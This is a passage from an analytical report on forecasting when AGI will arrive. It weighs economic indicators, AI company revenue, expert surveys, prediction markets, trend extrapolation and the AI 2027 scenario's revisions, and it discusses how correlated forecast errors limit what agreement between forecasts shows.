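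| Assumption about adoption | Chance of no acceleration if AGI is near | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises productivity within a year | 20% | 0.24 | 6% |
| Either is equally likely | 50% | 0.59 | 13% |
| AI takes a decade or more to raise productivity | 80% | 0.94 | 19% |

Employment figures have the same ambiguity. Layoffs were steady in September and job openings rose, so software was not replacing workers on a large scale. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, as we would expect if software were taking over paid work. But the share had been drifting down long before language models, and a declining series often sets new lows. A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of AGI being near seems generous enough.

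AI revenue is stronger evidence. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. By the end of October, Anthropic alone had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Investors had estimated OpenAI's rate at $70 billion, but Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that it was about $50 billion in September. The investors had used Anthropic's method of counting revenue, which differs from OpenAI's.

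Together that is roughly $130 billion a year, less than half of 1% of the American economy. The growth rate matters more than the level, because at a fourfold increase each year, $130 billion would become $3 trillion in a little over two years. Revenue could therefore look small until shortly before it became very large. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* says that Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. If that is growth over the previous quarter, it still compounds to more than fourfold a year. But the company's revenue target for 2028 is only $190–200 billion, which would mean much slower growth. Companies have reasons to give investors cautious targets, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects.

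Very useful AI that falls well short of AGI could also earn this much. If revenue growth this fast has a 60% chance of happening when AGI is near and a 25% chance when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2.4.

Interest rates measure what investors believe. A standard formula in economics makes the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) depend on expected growth:

r = ρ + θg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ is how much people prefer to have things now rather than later, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they grow richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. People who were sure of a boom would save less and borrow more, which would push rates up. Ordinary rates would show that most investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but investors could be wrong, or could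 expect AGI without expecting it to raise growth quickly. High rates wouldn't necessarily mean that investors expect AGI, either. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and borrowing on that scale can raise rates even if no lender believes in AGI.

Multiplying the middle productivity ratio by those for labour's share and revenue gives 0.59 × 1.2 × 2.4, or about 1.7, which raises the forecaster's probability from 20% to 30%. The three figures are not fully independent, so the true update is probably smaller. If the forecaster believes that AI raises productivity within a year, the combined ratio is about 0.7 and the probability falls to 14%. The economic evidence can therefore count for or against AGI being near, depending on how quickly the forecaster thinks businesses adopt new technology.

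## How the forecasting methods compare

Forecasts of AGI published since 2025 give central dates from 2027 to 2098. The dates vary partly because forecasters using different methods often word their forecasts differently and so predict different events. The methods also depend on different premises, and some methods draw heavily on others.

| Method | What forecasters predict | Premises | What would count against it | Overlap with other methods |
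|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | When machines could do every task or job | Researchers judge progress well, and all understand the question the same way | Dated predictions about single tasks turn out wrong | Small, apart from shared news |
| Panel of experts and superforecasters | Test scores, revenue and adoption by set dates | Skill on short questions carries over to long ones | Poor scores on questions that come due | Many questions use other groups' measures |
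| Prediction platform | When an event meets written criteria | The criteria amount to AGI, and individual errors cancel out | The event comes far from the predicted date | Large, since users read the other forecasts |
| Trend extrapolation | The level of one measure | Continuation, bridge and threshold premises | New results leave the trend | Supplies data to panels and models |
| Causal model | Milestones in AI research, then AGI | The model includes the main causes, with roughly correct strengths | Intermediate quantities, such as the research speed-up, fall outside the predicted range | Large, since modellers use trend data |

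### What AI researchers expect

The research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, asking researchers at leading AI conferences nearly identical questions four times. The main question is when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The numbers of respondents below are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates are from its wiki and from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest round.

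| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast. These surveys don't fit that pattern, since the expected wait fell by 27 years over eight years.

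An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), gave a similar date for an easier target: machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. It reported a 50% chance of this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts also asks when machines could do every occupation. Between the last two surveys, the forecast moved from 2116 to 2098, and the gap between it and the HLMI forecast shrank from 69 years to 56. Sarma and colleagues include economic deployment in full automation, but deployment can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and asked when jobs would become automatable. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND work, and the people who checked it seem to have missed this distinction.

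The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect AI to be better than people at everything, including AI research, two generations before it can do every job. The gap seems more likely to come from how the questions were framed. The occupation question follows a series of questions about particular jobs, so respondents may have had the hardest jobs in mind.

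The answers about mathematics have a similar problem. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That puts the solution in 2050, three years after their forecast for HLMI. In December 2024 they said about 2054, 12 years after their forecast for HLMI. Twelve years seems long, even though a machine could outperform every mathematician and still need time for a problem that hard. The combined answers fit together badly, but no respondent has to be inconsistent, because AI Impacts shows most questions to only a random 5–50% of the sample.

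The method of combining answers matters too. Half of the respondents give the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half give its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the n curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%. If 51% of respondents are sure that HLMI will arrive in the 2030s and the rest are sure that it won't arrive before 2100, the headline date falls in the 2030s. But if 2% of respondents move from the first group to the second, it jumps past 2100. Real answers are more spread out, so real headline dates are steadier, but they still hide a lot of disagreement. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends giving a range. It combines the task and occupation questions from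 2023 and estimates a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The sample may also make the dates somewhat late. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest survey, and 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that in 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than others and expected HLMI sooner. The *FAQ* calls the forecasts rough estimates. The latest answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, so they predate METR's time horizon and all of that year's mathematical results.

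### Does AGI need a breakthrough?

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of 475 researchers in a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. Someone can believe that AGI needs a new method and still expect researchers to find one soon, so this result alone doesn't show that AGI is far away, though people often cite it as evidence of that.

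Some researchers seem to expect AGI soon even though they think it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Before rounding, these groups total 66%, yet 52% of respondents said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% must have given one of those early dates and also said that a breakthrough was needed. The sample is small, and the poll defined AGI fairly loosely, as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

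### Panels, superforecasters and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their forecasts with the general public's. It also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median is 10%. By 2040, the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century", much less than the leaders of AI companies expect.

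LEAP asks about events with dates, so anyone can check whether its members were right. In 2025 they estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. The following year, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

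A panel's answers are easy to misinterpret, as one LEAP result shows. Panellists estimated what share of LEAP members would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* at first incorrectly presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario. A panellist could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23% of colleagues to judge it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

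Superforecasters' skill is well established only over short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Most AGI forecasts cover much longer periods. In another tournament, superforecasters and AI specialists did not come to agree on the risks from AI, even after months of discussion.

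Superforecasters were also more sceptical than specialists that the pace of AI progress would soon triple (8% against 20%). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, a condition that could soon become testable.

Platforms such as Metaculus collect forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A footnote in the same work gives 2030, five years from 2025, for questions with specific capability thresholds. Both figures predate METR's November findings. Platforms need events that someone can verify, so their criteria are narrower than most definitions of AGI, which probably makes the dates earlier.

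Real-money markets have an additional bias in the other direction. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2033, and a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A guaranteed dollar in seven years is worth 71 cents today, so a trader who is 90% sure should pay at most 64 cents. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will underestimate the trader's confidence. Little money is also traded on such distant questions, so a wealthy participant can move the price.

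Averaging in more forecasters helps only if they are good enough. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with AI forecasting systems. The professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They beat a team of all 274 systems by about 12 points. AI can now match skilled people on this kind of question, but it has no more of a track record on AGI than they do.

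### Trends from other data

The trend forecasts in earlier sections rely heavily on METR's tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead used more than 60,000 ratings that experienced workers gave AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

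A rough calculation gives the same answer. If the log-odds of success, ln[p/(1 − p)], keep rising at the constant rate that took p from 60% to 70% in five quarters, p would reach about 92% at the start of 2030 and 94% by the end of that year.

AI looks more capable in 2024 by these results than by METR's, which put the 50% horizon well under an hour, but its later improvement looks slower. The two sets of results use very different standards. Mertens and colleagues count work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success and include only text-based tasks. An AI system that succeeded 94% of the time by that standard would still be some way from AGI, particularly in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

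Task length, METR's unit, may also stop being a useful measure of progress before AI reaches AGI. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that a team can usually divide a month-long software project into shorter tasks, which isn't true of an hour spent finding one bug. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project while others did the pieces, so together they might handle projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But if it works well enough, a time horizon of a few weeks could matter as much as one of several years.

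### The record since 2025

Recent forecasts mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In October, Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
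| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
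| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders came closest, although they have obvious reasons to exaggerate. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. If the same rule applies to leaders who said in early 2026 that AGI was one to four years away, it would arrive between 2027 and 2038. Nobody knows whether the rule works over such long periods.

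One mistake affects most of the misses in the table. Todd placed several forecasts halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low test scores. In log-odds, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, nearly as large as the 0.81 from 10% to 20% and over three times the 0.20 from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who sees the first gain as only two percentage points will underestimate later progress.

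Even people who followed the field closely failed to predict the progress in mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict such progress, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

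Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and he finds none. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may even be too high. The same people expected progress on tests to take years longer than it did, but they were roughly right about everyday life. This suggests that economic change can't be inferred directly from test scores.

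Cotra's record is harder to judge. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of at least 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, close to her January forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks, so the figures may not be comparable. She had also correctly warned that METR might struggle to measure such long horizons.

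### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has the most public record of any causal forecast. It presented 2027 as the most likely year for the decisive events. The forecasters' median dates were later, which can happen when a forecast allows for long delays.

| Date | Assessment |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes over AI research in 2027 |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
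| February 2026 | Progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, AGI between 2029 and 2032 |
| August 2026 | Progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace |
| November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 |

The January row comes from Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. The February row comes from Observer (2026). The rows are for different milestones, so the swing from 2027 to 2034 and back looks larger than it was.

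The scenario covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At two-thirds of its pace, its events would take about 50 months and finish in mid-2029. At 70–90%, they would finish between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. These dates assume a steady pace, but the November revision is about the pace rising. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution to the speed of research is now five months ahead of the scenario, although overall progress had been behind. Revenue was also ahead. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion.

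Critics treated the delay in the AI 2027 forecast as a refutation. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote in November 2025 that AGI was not coming in 2027. A year later, the AI 2027 forecasters again expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Each revision is evidence of what will happen in 2027 only through whatever data prompted it.

Sound forecasts can change often, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. The *AI 2027* forecasts have moved in both directions. AI Impacts' survey dates moved earlier every time, and the Metaculus median moved 37 years earlier in about six years. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that people responded to news too slowly, although three survey revisions could all go the same way by luck. Many people brought their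 dates forward in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thinks they should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

### From short forecasts to AGI

No one has yet been able to check a forecast of AGI against its arrival, so the track record covers only nearer-term questions. In 2014 Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous AI predictions and proposed ways to judge a prediction before its date comes. They asked what kind of prediction it was, what method produced it, and whether experts handle that type of problem well. Experts tend to do well when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, but people forecasting AGI get almost no feedback. The three concluded that explicit models deserve more trust than expert judgement and that nearly everyone should be less certain.

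By these criteria, trend extrapolation and causal models are better than surveys because a critic can find the assumption that failed. The research speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report fell outside nearly all of their model's predictions, but they could at least look for the cause. A survey respondent who answered 2054 for a Millennium problem gave no reasoning that anyone could correct.

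Success on short questions is mainly evidence for the continuation premise. It doesn't show whether a measure represents general ability or what level would count as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept every result in Todd's table and still expect slow change, because their argument is about adoption. The results count far more against people whose forecasts of a late arrival for AGI depended on AI being bad at mathematics.

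The 28-year error about mathematics should probably shift the surveyed date for HLMI by much less than 28 years. HLMI requires every task, so the slowest task determines its date. If someone expects AI to succeed at mathematics in 2054 and at caring for patients in 2060, its success in mathematics is not by itself a reason to change the 2060 date. That date should move only if the person expected slow progress on both tasks for the same reasons, as may be true of many respondents.

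### Do the methods confirm each other?

Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models "independent", and argue that their shared movement towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. The forecasts did move earlier, but their independence is doubtful because the forecasters all saw ChatGPT, reasoning models and the same test results, and would be expected to revise their dates in the same direction. Their agreement supports the claim that AI progressed faster than people had expected, for which Todd's scores are more direct evidence. It doesn't confirm a particular date, and the forecasts still range from 2027 or soon after for the AI Futures Project to about 2033 for Metaculus and 2042 for the surveyed researchers.

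Shared errors greatly reduce the value of adding forecasts. If n forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as this number of independent forecasts:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If their forecast errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,580 researchers in the latest survey provide about as much information as five independent forecasters, and surveying a million researchers would not raise that number above five. Five forecasting methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.7 independent methods. Nobody has measured these correlations for AGI forecasts, but they are unlikely to be close to zero.

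Errors are probably most correlated among the forecasts that moved most in November. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest reason for updating, and Cotra works at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as part of a small world. If METR misjudged the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, several prominent forecasts would be wrong in the same direction, even if each forecaster reasoned carefully from the shared data.

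The December 2024 survey predates METR's findings, so they can't have influenced its respondents. But it is also based on the least information of the current forecasts, so the later date it predicts is weak evidence against the newer ones. Repeating the survey now would bring it up to date, but many respondents would have read about METR's report.

Separate measurements are a better check on a forecast than separate opinions. Workers' ratings, OpenAI's records of its own tasks and METR's tests can all be wrong, but for mostly different reasons. Naam uses such company records to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart predict progress that is too fast, though he accepts that many of the forecasters' past predictions were accurate. METR's trend currently reaches a month of unaided work in September 2027, while OpenAI's records, extended in the same way, reach it in mid-2029. If the two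 dates converged as more data came in, that would support a forecast much more strongly than another group's opinion based on the same METR report.
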